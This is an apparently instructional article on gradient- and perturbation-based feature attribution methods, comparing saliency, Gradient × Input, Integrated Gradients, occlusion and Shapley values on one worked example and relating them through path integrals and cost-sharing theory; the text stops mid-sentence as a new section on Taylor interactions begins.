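# Common formulations of gradient-based and perturbation-based attribution methods

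## What attribution methods compute, with one worked example

Feature attribution methods explain single predictions of a machine-learning model. A model takes in many numbers, such as the pixel intensities of a photograph or the entries on a loan application, and returns an output, such as a score for the label "dog" or an estimated risk of default. An attribution method scores each input number, or feature, by its contribution to that output. Engineers use these scores to see which features a model relies on. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, applied one such method to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, and found that the word "charles" counted toward classifying a question as yes/no.

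A model f takes an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) with d features and outputs a single number f(x), which for a classifier is the score of one class. Most methods also need a baseline x′, a reference input that represents the absence of features. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the baseline by analogy with how people assign blame, which involves considering what would have happened without the supposed cause. The usual baseline for images is a black picture, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still defines a baseline similarly, as an uninformative input to which the model gives a score near zero.

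Given a baseline x′, the amount to explain is f(x) − f(x′). An attribution method satisfies completeness if its scores add up to this difference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), describes completeness as the nearest thing to a target that all methods share. It is a weak target because it fixes the total but not how that total is divided among the features.

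### Sensitivity and contribution

"How much did this feature matter?" can mean two different things even in a model simple enough to read off the page. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an investor whose capital after ten years is

C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the sums put into two investments. Suppose the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, for a final capital of 115,000. If the investor wants to know where the next dollar should go, the coefficients 1.05 and 10 settle it: the second investment returns almost ten times as much. If the investor wants to know where the 115,000 came from, the scores are 105,000 and 10,000, and the first investment is far ahead.

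The coefficients are a local attribution, which describes the effect of a small change to the input. The dollar amounts are an attribution relative to a baseline (here, investing nothing), which describes the effect of each feature's presence. Ancona and colleagues call the latter "global", but elsewhere that word usually refers to a feature's importance over a whole data set, so the longer name is safer. The investment with the larger dollar amount (105,000 against 10,000) is the worse place for the next dollar because its coefficient is smaller.

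In a linear model the coefficient of a feature is the same everywhere, and a contribution is just coefficient times amount. Neural networks offer no such convenience, because the effect of a feature depends on its current value and on the other features. A function of two features is enough to show what goes wrong. Take as the running example

f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + x₁²·x₂, at the input x = (2, 1), with baseline x′ = (0, 0).

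The output is f(2, 1) = 1 + 4 = 5, and f(0, 0) = 0, so there is a difference of 5 to attribute to the two features. The first term depends only on x₂, while the second is zero whenever either feature is zero.

Five methods follow, each applied to this function. Others exist, among them LIME and SmoothGrad, which work from many altered copies of the input.

### Saliency and Gradient × Input

Saliency is the gradient of the output with respect to each feature, taken at the input:

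saliencyᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ at x, often in absolute value.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced saliency maps for image classifiers, and credits Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique from 2010. In a linear classifier, the absolute value of a pixel's weight gives its importance. The paper applies this idea to a network by replacing the network with its best linear approximation around the image in question. The pixels whose weights in that approximation have the largest absolute values are the ones that need to change least to affect the class score most. Computing these weights takes a single backward pass through the network (the same computation that training uses), however many pixels there are. Ancona and colleagues point out that taking the absolute value hides whether a feature counted for or against the output.

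For the running example, ∂f/∂x₁ = 2·x₁·x₂ = 4 and ∂f/∂x₂ = 1 + x₁² = 5. These derivatives describe how the output responds to small changes in each input. Raising x₁ from 2 to 2.01 increases the output by 0.0401, and raising x₂ from 1 to 1.01 increases it by 0.05.

Gradient × Input multiplies each gradient by the value of the feature:

Gradient × Inputᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ at x.

The method goes back to Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016). In *Not Just A Black Box*, they observed that multiplying the gradient by the input improved saliency maps considerably. They explained that the product estimates how the output would change if the input went to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant along the way. The method takes no more computation than saliency. In the investment example, it gives exactly the 105,000 and 10,000 dollars.

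In the running example, the scores are 2·4 = 8 for x₁ and 1·5 = 5 for x₂. The score for x₂ is correct because f is linear in x₂, so setting x₂ to zero lowers the output by 5. The score for x₁ is much too high, since setting x₁ to zero lowers the output from 5 to f(0, 1) = 1, a drop of only 4. The error arises because the score uses only the slope at x₁ = 2, and the function flattens as x₁ approaches zero. The two scores add up to 13, so completeness also fails.

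A method can also make the opposite error and give no credit to a feature that affects the output. Sundararajan and colleagues use the one-feature function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so saliency and Gradient × Input both give the feature nothing, although moving it from 0 to 2 produced the entire output. Shrikumar and colleagues found a similar problem in a network they trained to recognise DNA sequences containing both the GATA and CAGATG patterns, where Gradient × Input missed GATA.

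### Integrated Gradients

If the trouble is that one gradient stands in for a whole journey, the obvious repair is to take gradients along the way. Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to do this. It multiplies the difference between input and baseline by the average gradient on the straight line between them:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the input). The question behind it is how to divide the whole change in output among the features when all of them move from baseline to input together. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus: adding up the gradients along a route, each weighted by the movement in its direction, recovers the total change from one end to the other. In the flat example above, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, which averages to 1/2.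 Multiplied by the distance 2, that gives a score of 1, the full amount.

In the running example, the line consists of the points (2α, α). Along it, ∂f/∂x₁ = 2·(2α)·α = 4α², which averages 4/3, so the score for x₁ is 2 · 4/3 = 8/3. Similarly, ∂f/∂x₂ = 1 + 4α², which averages 7/3, so the score for x₂ is 1 · 7/3 = 7/3. The scores sum to 5, which equals f(2, 1) − f(0, 0), as required.

Implementations approximate the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient computations usually come within 5 per cent of the integral, though a highly nonlinear translation network took 100 to 1,000. By completeness, the scores should add up to roughly f(x) − f(x′), and if they don't, the sum needs more points.

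The formula is decades older than its use on neural networks. It comes from *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (Aumann and Shapley, 1968), a study of games with infinitely many players, none of whom is individually significant. Economists later used the same mathematics to divide the cost of a joint project among those who requested it.

### Occlusion

A different approach leaves gradients alone and simply takes a feature away. Occlusion is the drop in output when one feature goes to its baseline value and the others stay as they are:

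occlusionᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ).

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position to test whether the network had located the object or was relying on its surroundings. One photograph showed a Pomeranian and a ball. For most positions of the square, the network's top label remained "pomeranian", but when the square covered the dog's face and left the ball visible, the label changed to "tennis ball".

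Ancona and colleagues reduce the method to its simplest version, which sets one feature at a time to zero. For d features, it needs d + 1 runs of the model, one on the intact input and one for each feature, and no access to the model's internals. This is slow for images with many thousands of pixels, and some related methods take hours for a single image. Removing pixels in patches is faster, but the patch size affects the result. In one of their examples, only the larger patches highlighted the main subject.

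In the running example, f(0, 1) = 1 and f(2, 0) = 0, so the scores are 5 − 1 = 4 and 5 − 0 = 5. They add up to 9, which is 4 more than the output of 5. Removing either feature makes the term x₁²·x₂ zero, so both scores include its full value of 4.

Occlusion can also understate the importance of inputs. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) give the example of the logical expression "1 OR 1", which is true. The expression stays true when either value is masked alone, so both values get a score of zero, as if neither were responsible for the result.

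### The Shapley value

The remedy that Štrumbelj and Kononenko propose is to look at every subset of features, which requires a rule for what the model outputs when only some features are present. Such a rule is a value function, written v(S), where S is the set of features present. The simplest keeps the features in S at their input values and puts all the others at the baseline:

v(S) = f(x_S ; x′ for the rest).

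*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls the resulting method Baseline Shapley. In the running example, v(∅) = f(0, 0) = 0, v({1}) = f(2, 0) = 0, v({2}) = f(0, 1) = 1 and v({1, 2}) = f(2, 1) = 5.

Now add the features one by one in some order and write down how much each adds to v on arrival. If x₁ comes first it adds 0, and x₂ then adds 5. If x₂ comes first it adds 1, and x₁ then adds 4. The Shapley value of a feature is its average over all orders, so x₁ gets (0 + 4)/2 = 2 and x₂ gets (5 + 1)/2 = 3. The general formula groups together the orders in which the same set S arrives before feature i:

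φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)!/d! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Completeness holds because in every order the additions run from v(∅) = f(x′) to v of the full set, f(x).

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953. According to Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, it became a central concept of cooperative game theory, the study of what groups of players can achieve together. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as an unbiased measure of a player's expected worth to a coalition that forms at random. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the idea to individual model predictions, with features as the players, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave it the name most practitioners use, SHAP.

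Much of its appeal rests on a uniqueness theorem. The Shapley value is the only rule for which the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets zero, and the shares in the sum of two games are the sums of the shares in each. Sundararajan and Najmi are not persuaded by this theorem as an argument for any particular explanation method. They have a point, since the theorem applies only once a value function has been chosen, and there are many to choose from. Štrumbelj and Kononenko, for instance, average the model's output over all possible values of the absent features, each equally likely, instead of using a baseline. With both values unknown, "OR" is true in three cases out of four, so only 1/4 is left to explain in "1 OR 1", and each value gets 1/8. With a baseline of (0, 0), the full 1 is left to explain, and each value gets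 1/2.

Computing Shapley values exactly requires evaluating v on every subset of the d features, or 2ᵈ evaluations, which is over a million for 20 features. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. With more features, practitioners sample orders at random, but even a single order takes d runs of the model. Sundararajan and colleagues note that this is 10,000 runs for an image of 100 by 100 pixels. Statisticians are still working on the problem. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) covers how to draw the subsets and how to estimate the error.

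### The scores side by side

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum | Cost for d features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 4 | 5 | 9 | 1 gradient |
| Gradient × Input | 8 | 5 | 13 | 1 gradient |
| Occlusion | 4 | 5 | 9 | d + 1 model runs |
| Shapley value (baseline version) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2ᵈ model runs, if exact |
| Integrated Gradients | 8/3 | 7/3 | 5 | usually 20 to 300 gradients |

Saliency and occlusion agree here by coincidence. At the input (3, 1), saliency would be (6, 10) and occlusion would be (9, 10). They also have different units, since saliency measures output per unit of feature and occlusion measures output.

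The last two rows are more troublesome because the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients rank the features in opposite orders, even though they use the same baseline and both satisfy completeness, with attributions that sum to 5. Both methods give x₂ the 1 unit from the term x₂, but they divide the 4 units from x₁²·x₂ differently. The Shapley value adds features one at a time, and since neither feature yields any of the 4 units without the other, it splits them evenly, 2 and 2. Integrated Gradients moves both features together and gives x₁ twice as much as x₂ (8/3 against 4/3), because x₁ is squared in the product.

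Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can divide the same output differently, and it is hard to say which division is right. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients gives the whole output of 1 to x₁, the smaller input, while the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, and they concede that a preference for either seems somewhat subjective. Sundararajan and Najmi discuss (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), where the output is 216. Integrated Gradients divides it into 180 and 36, the same 5-to-1 ratio as the inputs, and the Shapley value divides it into 170 and 46. They find the Integrated Gradients division a bit more principled. They also note a practical difference for images with a black baseline: Integrated Gradients runs the model on dimmer versions of the photograph, whereas the Shapley computation runs it on mixtures of original and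 black pixels, which are less like real images.

On a linear model with a zero baseline, Gradient × Input, occlusion, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients all return the same scores, which for the investor are 105,000 and 10,000 dollars. Even on nonlinear models, several of the methods can be written as integrals of gradients along different paths, but their scores can still differ, as the table shows.

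### What the baseline decides

Attributions depend on the baseline. If the baseline in the running example moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), the output there is still 0, so there are still 5 units to divide. The Shapley value becomes (3/2, 7/2) and Integrated Gradients becomes (5/3, 10/3). The two methods no longer disagree about the ranking, since both now put x₂ first, although the model and the prediction are unchanged. Sarpong and Commey show the same dependence with a simpler function, x₁·x₂ at (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives (1/2, 1/2) from the baseline (0, 0) but (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0), because x₁ already has its final value there.

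Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and conveys a complete absence of signal. The second condition matters because a carefully doctored photograph of a microscope can also score zero for "elephant", and a comparison with it would partly reflect the doctoring. For text, they replace each word's vector with zeros. No real word has this vector, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words vectors close to zero.

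A baseline of zero is convenient but not neutral. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between a feature's value and its baseline, so under a zero baseline, a feature whose value is close to zero gets almost no attribution, however the model uses it. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) lists this as a disadvantage of the method. In a black-and-white drawing with a black baseline, the black lines would get zero attribution. In tabular data, the meaning of zero can be arbitrary, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows with a model that uses height, weight and gender. Nobody has a height of zero, and whoever prepares the data chooses which gender to code as 0. With the average person as the baseline, the coding no longer affects the scores, but someone of average height and weight then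 gets zero attribution for both.

Sometimes the purpose of the explanation determines the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi consider an applicant who was refused a bank loan and wants to know what to do about it. If the baseline uses the applicant's own age, age gets a score of zero, and the method attributes the whole difference to things the applicant can change, such as finishing high school.

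## Proofs that write the methods as integrals of gradients along paths

Occlusion and the Shapley value need only the model's outputs, while Integrated Gradients uses its gradients. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the difference between two outputs equals the integral of the gradient along any path between the two inputs. Methods that compare outputs therefore implicitly integrate gradients too, so all these methods differ mostly in which paths they use.

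### Occlusion and the Shapley value as integrals

Ancona and colleagues rewrite occlusion in this way. Hold every feature except xᵢ at its input value, and slide xᵢ from its baseline to its input value. The output changes by exactly the occlusion score, so

occlusionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ + α(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)) dα.

This is the formula for Integrated Gradients, except that only feature i moves and the others stay at their final values. In the running example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + x₁²·x₂ at (2, 1) with baseline (0, 0), occlusion of x₁ follows the path (2α, 1). Along this path, ∂f/∂x₁ = 4α, which averages 2, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the score of 4. On the diagonal path that Integrated Gradients follows, the same derivative averages only 4/3, because x₂ increases with x₁ instead of staying at 1.

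In occlusion, each feature has its own segment, and all the segments end at the input. The segments don't form a single path from the baseline, so the scores need not sum to f(x) − f(x′).

The Shapley value does use complete paths. Each ordering of the features gives a path from the baseline to the input along which the features change one at a time. Since only one feature changes on each segment, integrating the partial derivative for that feature over the segment gives the amount the feature adds to the output. In the running example, x₁ gets 0 on the path through (2, 0), because ∂f/∂x₁ = 2·x₁·x₂ is zero while x₂ is zero. It gets 4 on the path through (0, 1), so its Shapley value is the average, 2. Occlusion counts only what each feature adds when it changes last, which is 4 for x₁ and 5 for x₂.

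With a zero baseline, Gradient × Input replaces the average gradient along the path with the gradient at the input. The occlusion path and the straight-line path of Integrated Gradients both end at the input, so Gradient × Input is a one-point approximation to both methods. Saliency uses the same gradient but does not multiply it by the distance from the baseline, so it gives a rate of change rather than a difference in output accumulated along a path.

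In the running example, the four methods that do multiply by distance use these average gradients:

| Method | Where it takes the gradient | Average for x₁ | Average for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | at the input | 4 | 5 |
| Occlusion | on the segment that ends at the input | 2 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients | on the diagonal | 4/3 | 7/3 |
| Shapley value | on the axis-parallel routes, averaged over orders | 1 | 3 |

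Multiplying by the distances, 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, gives the scores.

### Path methods in cost sharing

The general theory of such paths comes from economics, where the problem was to divide a joint cost among the demands that caused it. The demands correspond to features, the cost function to the model, and zero demand to the baseline. The diagonal path comes from Aumann and Shapley's work on games with infinitely many players. According to *Potential, consistency, and cost allocation prices* (2004), Billera, Heath and Raanan turned it into a pricing rule, known as Aumann–Shapley pricing. Their 1978 paper was about internal telephone billing rates.

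Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, extended the framework from costs to the change in any function between two points. A path method follows a route γ(t) from the baseline at t = 0 to the input at t = 1, on which no feature ever moves away from its final value. The score of feature i is

scoreᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt,

where γᵢ′(t) is the speed at which the feature is moving. Weighted averages of several routes also count as path methods.

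Completeness holds on every such path for the same reason as for Integrated Gradients, and averaging over paths preserves the total. A feature that f does not depend on gets a score of zero, because its derivative is zero everywhere. If f never decreases as a feature increases, a feature that increased from the baseline to the input cannot get a negative score, because its derivative is never negative and the path never moves backwards.

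In their example, a firm buys a good abroad, and its spending is the amount times the price times the exchange rate. Suppose the amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the gradient at the end point, as Gradient × Input does with a zero baseline, gives 18 for the amount, 82.5 for the price and 30 for the exchange rate. These sum to 130.5, but spending rose by only 86. The path formula for a product of three variables gives about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which sum to 86.

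The two most important path methods here are the Aumann–Shapley and Shapley–Shubik rules. Aumann–Shapley changes all features together along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and for neural networks it is Integrated Gradients. Shapley–Shubik averages the attributions over all paths that change one feature at a time. Sundararajan and Najmi call it Baseline Shapley.

*Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (Friedman, 2004) gives a direct proof that additive cost-sharing rules are sums of path methods, and a working paper by Friedman spells out the conditions. A rule must be a weighted average of path methods, possibly infinitely many of them, if the shares in a sum of two cost functions are the sums of the shares in each and a demand that never affects the cost pays nothing. Occlusion meets both conditions and falls outside the theorem only because its scores need not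 sum to the total, whereas cost shares must. Sun and Sundararajan suspected that the theorem also holds for functions that can decrease as well as increase, but did not prove it.

The theorem does not specify the path, and narrowing it down takes further axioms. Serial cost sharing, one rule that Friedman covers, raises all demands at the same speed until the smallest is met, then continues raising the rest. In the running example, this path goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and then to (2, 1). The scores are 11/3 and 4/3, another division of the same 5 units.

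### From edges to the diagonal

Sun and Sundararajan also describe how the Shapley–Shubik rule turns into the Aumann–Shapley rule. They divide each feature's change from its baseline value to its input value into k equal steps, shuffle the steps of all the features into a random order, and average the scores over all such orders. With k = 1, this average is the Shapley value. As k grows, the features tend to complete about the same fraction of their steps at any moment, so the random paths concentrate around the diagonal and the average approaches Integrated Gradients.

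In the running example, the scores with k steps are 8/3 − 2/(3k) for x₁ and 7/3 + 2/(3k) for x₂. One step gives (2, 3), two steps give (7/3, 8/3), four steps give a tie at 2.5 each, and with five or more steps x₁ scores higher. The two methods rank the features in opposite orders only because one moves them in large steps and the other in infinitely small ones.

This limit is useful in practice when the number of features is arbitrary. In *OperatorSHAP*, Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) explain models that accept measurements of a physical field, such as airflow, on any grid. Halving the spacing of a one-dimensional grid doubles the number of features and changes every Shapley value. They therefore attribute the output to regions of space using an Aumann–Shapley density, which does not depend on the grid. They prove that this density exists for sufficiently smooth models and that finite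 Shapley values converge to it as the grid becomes finer. A network trained to predict the density produced explanations on both 8-by-8 and 16-by-16 grids without retraining.

### Owen's multilinear extension

The axis-parallel routes run through the model's own input space, so they give the Shapley value only when absent features take a fixed baseline value. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, offered a construction that works for any value function v. It extends v from sets of features to all points of a cube with one coordinate zⱼ, between 0 and 1, for each feature:

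g(z) = Σ over all S of v(S) · (product of zⱼ for j in S) · (product of 1 − zⱼ for j not in S).

If each feature j is present independently with probability zⱼ, then g(z) is the expected value of v. At a corner of the cube, every probability is 0 or 1, so g equals v for the set of features present there. g is called the multilinear extension because it is linear in each coordinate.

Owen's theorem is that the Shapley value is an integral along the main diagonal of this cube:

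φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂zᵢ (t, t, …, t) dt.

The derivative is the expected amount that feature i adds to a random set in which each other feature appears with probability t. A particular set S of size s has probability tˢ · (1 − t)ᵈ⁻ˢ⁻¹. Integrating this over t from 0 to 1 gives s!·(d − s − 1)!/d!, which is the weight of S in the Shapley formula. The Shapley value is therefore Integrated Gradients on g. Sun and Sundararajan state this result as the Aumann–Shapley method applied to Owen's function.

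In the running example, v is 1 for x₂ alone, 5 for both features and 0 otherwise, so the extension is

g(z₁, z₂) = (1 − z₁)·z₂·1 + z₁·z₂·5 = z₂ + 4·z₁·z₂.

For comparison, put the model on the same cube by writing x₁ = 2·z₁ and x₂ = z₂, so that 0 stands for the baseline and 1 for the input. This change of units leaves Integrated Gradients unaffected, since the gradient for x₁ doubles and the distance halves. The model becomes

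f = z₂ + 4·z₁²·z₂.

f differs from g only in the square on z₁, which has no effect at the corners, where z₁ is 0 or 1. Along the diagonal, the derivatives of g are 4t and 1 + 4t, which average 2 and 3. The derivatives of f are 8t² and 1 + 4t², which average 8/3 and 7/3. Since f and g agree at the corners, the gap between (2, 3) and (8/3, 7/3) comes entirely from points between them. At the centre of the cube, for instance, g is 1.5, the average of the four corner values, while f is 1, the model's output for the half-strength input (1, 0.5).

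Whether those points should affect the attribution depends on the features. A photograph at half brightness is a meaningful input. A point halfway between two codes for a categorical feature may be meaningless, and Owen's interpolation then has the advantage of never evaluating the model there. The interpolation also works for models without useful gradients. A decision tree's output is constant except where it jumps, so Integrated Gradients gives every feature zero, as Stiller and colleagues note for piecewise-constant outputs in general. Owen's g for the same tree is a polynomial, so it has a derivative everywhere.

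### When the two rules agree

Sun and Sundararajan proved that Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley agree for every baseline and input if and only if the model is a multilinear function plus a sum of functions of one feature each. A multilinear function contains no feature to a power higher than one, so the firm's spending is multilinear, unlike x₁²·x₂. The functions of one feature can have any shape, because both methods credit each feature with the change in its own function. For other models, the methods may still agree at a particular baseline and input because of symmetry, as they do for x₁²·x₂² between (0, 0) and (1, 1).

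With two features, the proof compares two triangles. By Green's theorem, the difference between a feature's scores on two routes equals the integral of the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ over the area between them. The diagonal cuts the square into two triangles, each bordered by one of the axis-parallel routes.

In the running example, the mixed derivative on the cube is 8·z₁. Its integral is 8/3 over the lower triangle, where z₁ is large, and 4/3 over the upper one. The score of x₂ is 7/3 on the diagonal, which is the Integrated Gradients path. It is 8/3 higher on one axis-parallel route, giving 5, and 4/3 lower on the other, giving 1. Averaging the two routes gives x₂ a score of 3, which is 2/3 above its Integrated Gradients score. If the mixed derivative is constant, as it is for a multilinear function, the integrals over the two triangles are equal and the differences cancel in the average.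 Conversely, if they cancel in every rectangle, the mixed derivative must be constant.

Neural networks rarely satisfy this condition. Even a single ReLU of a sum, ReLU(x₁ + x₂), violates it. Between the baseline (−1, 0) and the input (0, 3), Integrated Gradients attributes 0.75 to x₁ and 2.25 to x₂, while the Shapley values are 0.5 and 2.5.

When the condition holds, the scores take much less computation. For a multilinear function with N terms, Sun and Sundararajan compute them in a number of steps proportional to d²·N, whereas the Shapley formula sums over 2ᵈ sets. They also prove that every path method on multilinear functions is a weighted average over orders of the features.

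The condition also explains why Integrated Gradients is sensitive to how the data is encoded. Suppose the running example received u = x₁² as its first feature instead of x₁. The model would become x₂ + u·x₂, which has the same outputs but is multilinear, and Integrated Gradients would return (2, 3) instead of (8/3, 7/3). The Shapley value is (2, 3) under both encodings. Sun and Sundararajan cite a proof by Sprumont and Wang that the Shapley–Shubik rule gives the same attributions under every re-encoding that preserves the order of a feature's values. This is an advantage for features whose scale is a matter of convention, such as a sum of money that could equally well be represented by its logarithm.

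### Other routes from baseline to input

Since completeness holds on every path, researchers can change the path without losing it. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists many alternative paths for images. Guided Integrated Gradients moves the pixels with the smallest gradients first. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a blurred copy of the image and sharpens it. Other methods use a generative model to keep the intermediate images realistic, or average over random paths.

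Kim and colleagues construct their path using a singular value decomposition, which writes the difference between input and baseline as a sum of simple patterns. The path adds the strongest patterns first, usually large shapes and areas of contrast, and adds fine texture and noise last. A parameter ω sets how much these additions overlap. At ω = 1, all the patterns grow together and the path is the ordinary straight line. Kim and colleagues use ω = 0.4. The rest of Integrated Gradients is unchanged, including the black baseline.

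Kim and colleagues measured how quickly a ResNet18 classifier's confidence changes on ImageNet photographs when the top-scoring pixels are added or removed. The spectral path scored 0.342, the blur path 0.312 and the straight line 0.159, and the spectral path took about 16 per cent more time than the straight line. On a data set of pet breeds with the same type of network, the blur path scored higher than the spectral path, 0.546 to 0.521. In a pilot study on text, the spectral path came close to ordinary Integrated Gradients only when ω was large, which makes the path nearly straight. Kim and colleagues caution that the decomposition gives the best approximation to the image at each level of complexity, but that this does not make the resulting scores more faithful to the model.

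The spectral route satisfies completeness but can break Sun and Sundararajan's rule that no feature moves away from its final value. Take an image of four pixels in a square, with brightness 1 and 1 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row, on a black baseline. The strongest pattern alone raises the black pixel to about 0.45, and the second pattern brings it back to 0. A pixel that is identical in the baseline and the input can thus receive a nonzero score. This may be useful for a black line on a black baseline, which always gets a score of zero on the straight route. However, the spectral route loses the guarantee about signs, so a pixel that is brighter in the input than in the baseline can get a negative score even if the model's output never falls when that pixel gets brighter.

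Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, introduce Reveal-IG, which keeps the integral but runs the path through distributions of inputs instead of individual inputs. They observe that completeness needs only a quantity that changes between the start and end of the path, and they use the model's average output over the distribution. For an image, the distribution begins as pure noise and gradually narrows around the photograph. For tabular data, each feature begins with roughly the spread of its values in the training data and narrows to the observed value. A feature's score is the part of the change in average output that comes from its own distribution.

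They were motivated by a weakness of integrating along a straight line. In a two-feature test, they moved a small bump in the function around a circle and recorded the scores at a fixed input far from the bump. Integrated Gradients scores changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the line from baseline to input. Reveal-IG showed the same effect more weakly. They also repeated the subdivision into k steps with distributions in place of values, and found that the Shapley value's preference for axis directions faded as k grew.

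On images, Reveal-IG did best at separating evidence for a class from evidence against it. In a ResNet-50 test that ranked pixels by positive evidence, it scored 0.234, and the next best method scored 0.104. Results on tabular data were mixed, and KernelSHAP, a sampling method for Shapley values, did better on all three data sets in a test of whether the scores had the right sign. Reveal-IG needs no model gradients for tabular data, so it also works on decision trees. It is slow, taking about 1.1 seconds per image against 0.165 for Integrated Gradients, and 1.5 seconds against a few milliseconds on one tabular data set.

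Completeness also means something slightly different in Reveal-IG. The final distribution for images still has some spread, so the scores account for the model's average output over inputs near the photograph. If the running example ended with independent normal distributions around 2 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.25, the average output would be 1 + (4 + 0.0625) = 5.0625, and the scores would account for that average instead of the model's output of 5.

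### Sampling along Owen's diagonal

Other work uses Owen's integral to estimate the Shapley value without changing its definition. *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (Okhrati and Lipani, 2020) presents an algorithm that steps through values of t from 0 to 1. At each value, it draws random sets that include every feature with probability t, records how much each feature adds to them, and averages the results. A second version also evaluates the complement of each random set, which amounts to a draw at 1 − t and halves the number of random sets to generate. In the paper's experiments on neural networks, the estimates varied less than those from sampling random orders.

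Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, apply the integral to a value function v(S) defined as the accuracy of a model retrained on only the features in S. Each evaluation therefore requires a complete training run, and the scores describe a feature's importance for the whole data set. Owen's theorem still applies unchanged, but a path through a single model's input space would make no sense here.

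They evaluate the derivative at 11 or 21 equally spaced points and combine the values by Simpson's rule, which approximates the integral. The two end points need no sampling. At t = 0 no other feature is present, so the derivative is what the feature adds on its own. At t = 1 all the others are present, so the derivative is the occlusion score. In the running example these values are 0 and 4 for x₁, and 1 and 5 for x₂. With two features the derivative is a straight line in t, so the average of the end values is the Shapley value. With more features the derivative can curve, so the points in between are needed too.

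At those points Liu and colleagues favour very small and very large sets, which are few and serve for all the features at once. This saves computation, but they acknowledge that the method no longer estimates the exact Shapley value. They prove that it estimates a semivalue, a weighted sum of the amounts a feature adds to different sets, with weights that depend only on the size of the set. A semivalue may not satisfy completeness. On a data set with 15 features and a model built from decision trees, the method took 14.7 seconds, compared with about 11.5 minutes for the exact computation, and the seven top-ranked features were the same. The exact values did not always give the better ranking. When Liu and colleagues removed features from the top of each ranking and retrained the model, the exact Shapley ranking caused the steepest loss of accuracy in only one of the four settings where they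 could compute it.

The most extreme shortcut is to use a single point on the diagonal. Owen (1975), in *Multilinear extensions and the banzhaf value*, showed that the derivative at the midpoint of the cube is the Banzhaf value, an older measure of voting power that gives every set of other players the same weight. The Banzhaf value replaces the Shapley value's average of gradients with one gradient, much as Gradient × Input does for Integrated Gradients, but takes it at the middle of the path instead of the end. For two features, the midpoint gives the exact Shapley values, which are again 2 and 3 in the running example. With three features, the attributions may not add up to the output being explained. For example, if the output is the product of three features that are each 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, the midpoint gives each feature 1/4, for a total of 3/4, while the output is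 1.

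## Proofs that split the output into separate and joint effects

The running example is f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + x₁²·x₂ at (2, 1) with baseline (0, 0). Gradient × Input, occlusion, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients disagree here only over the 4 units from x₁²·x₂, which neither feature produces alone. Several proofs generalise this by splitting a model's output into effects of single features and joint effects of sets of features. An attribution method is then a rule for assigning the joint effects to features. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) describe fourteen methods this way in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*.

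### Taylor terms and the Harsanyi dividend

Deng and colleagues start from the Taylor series of the model around the baseline, which writes a smooth function as a sum of products of powers of the distances xⱼ − x′ⱼ. Each term has a degree vector κ = (κ₁, …, κ_d), which lists the power of each feature. The term itself is

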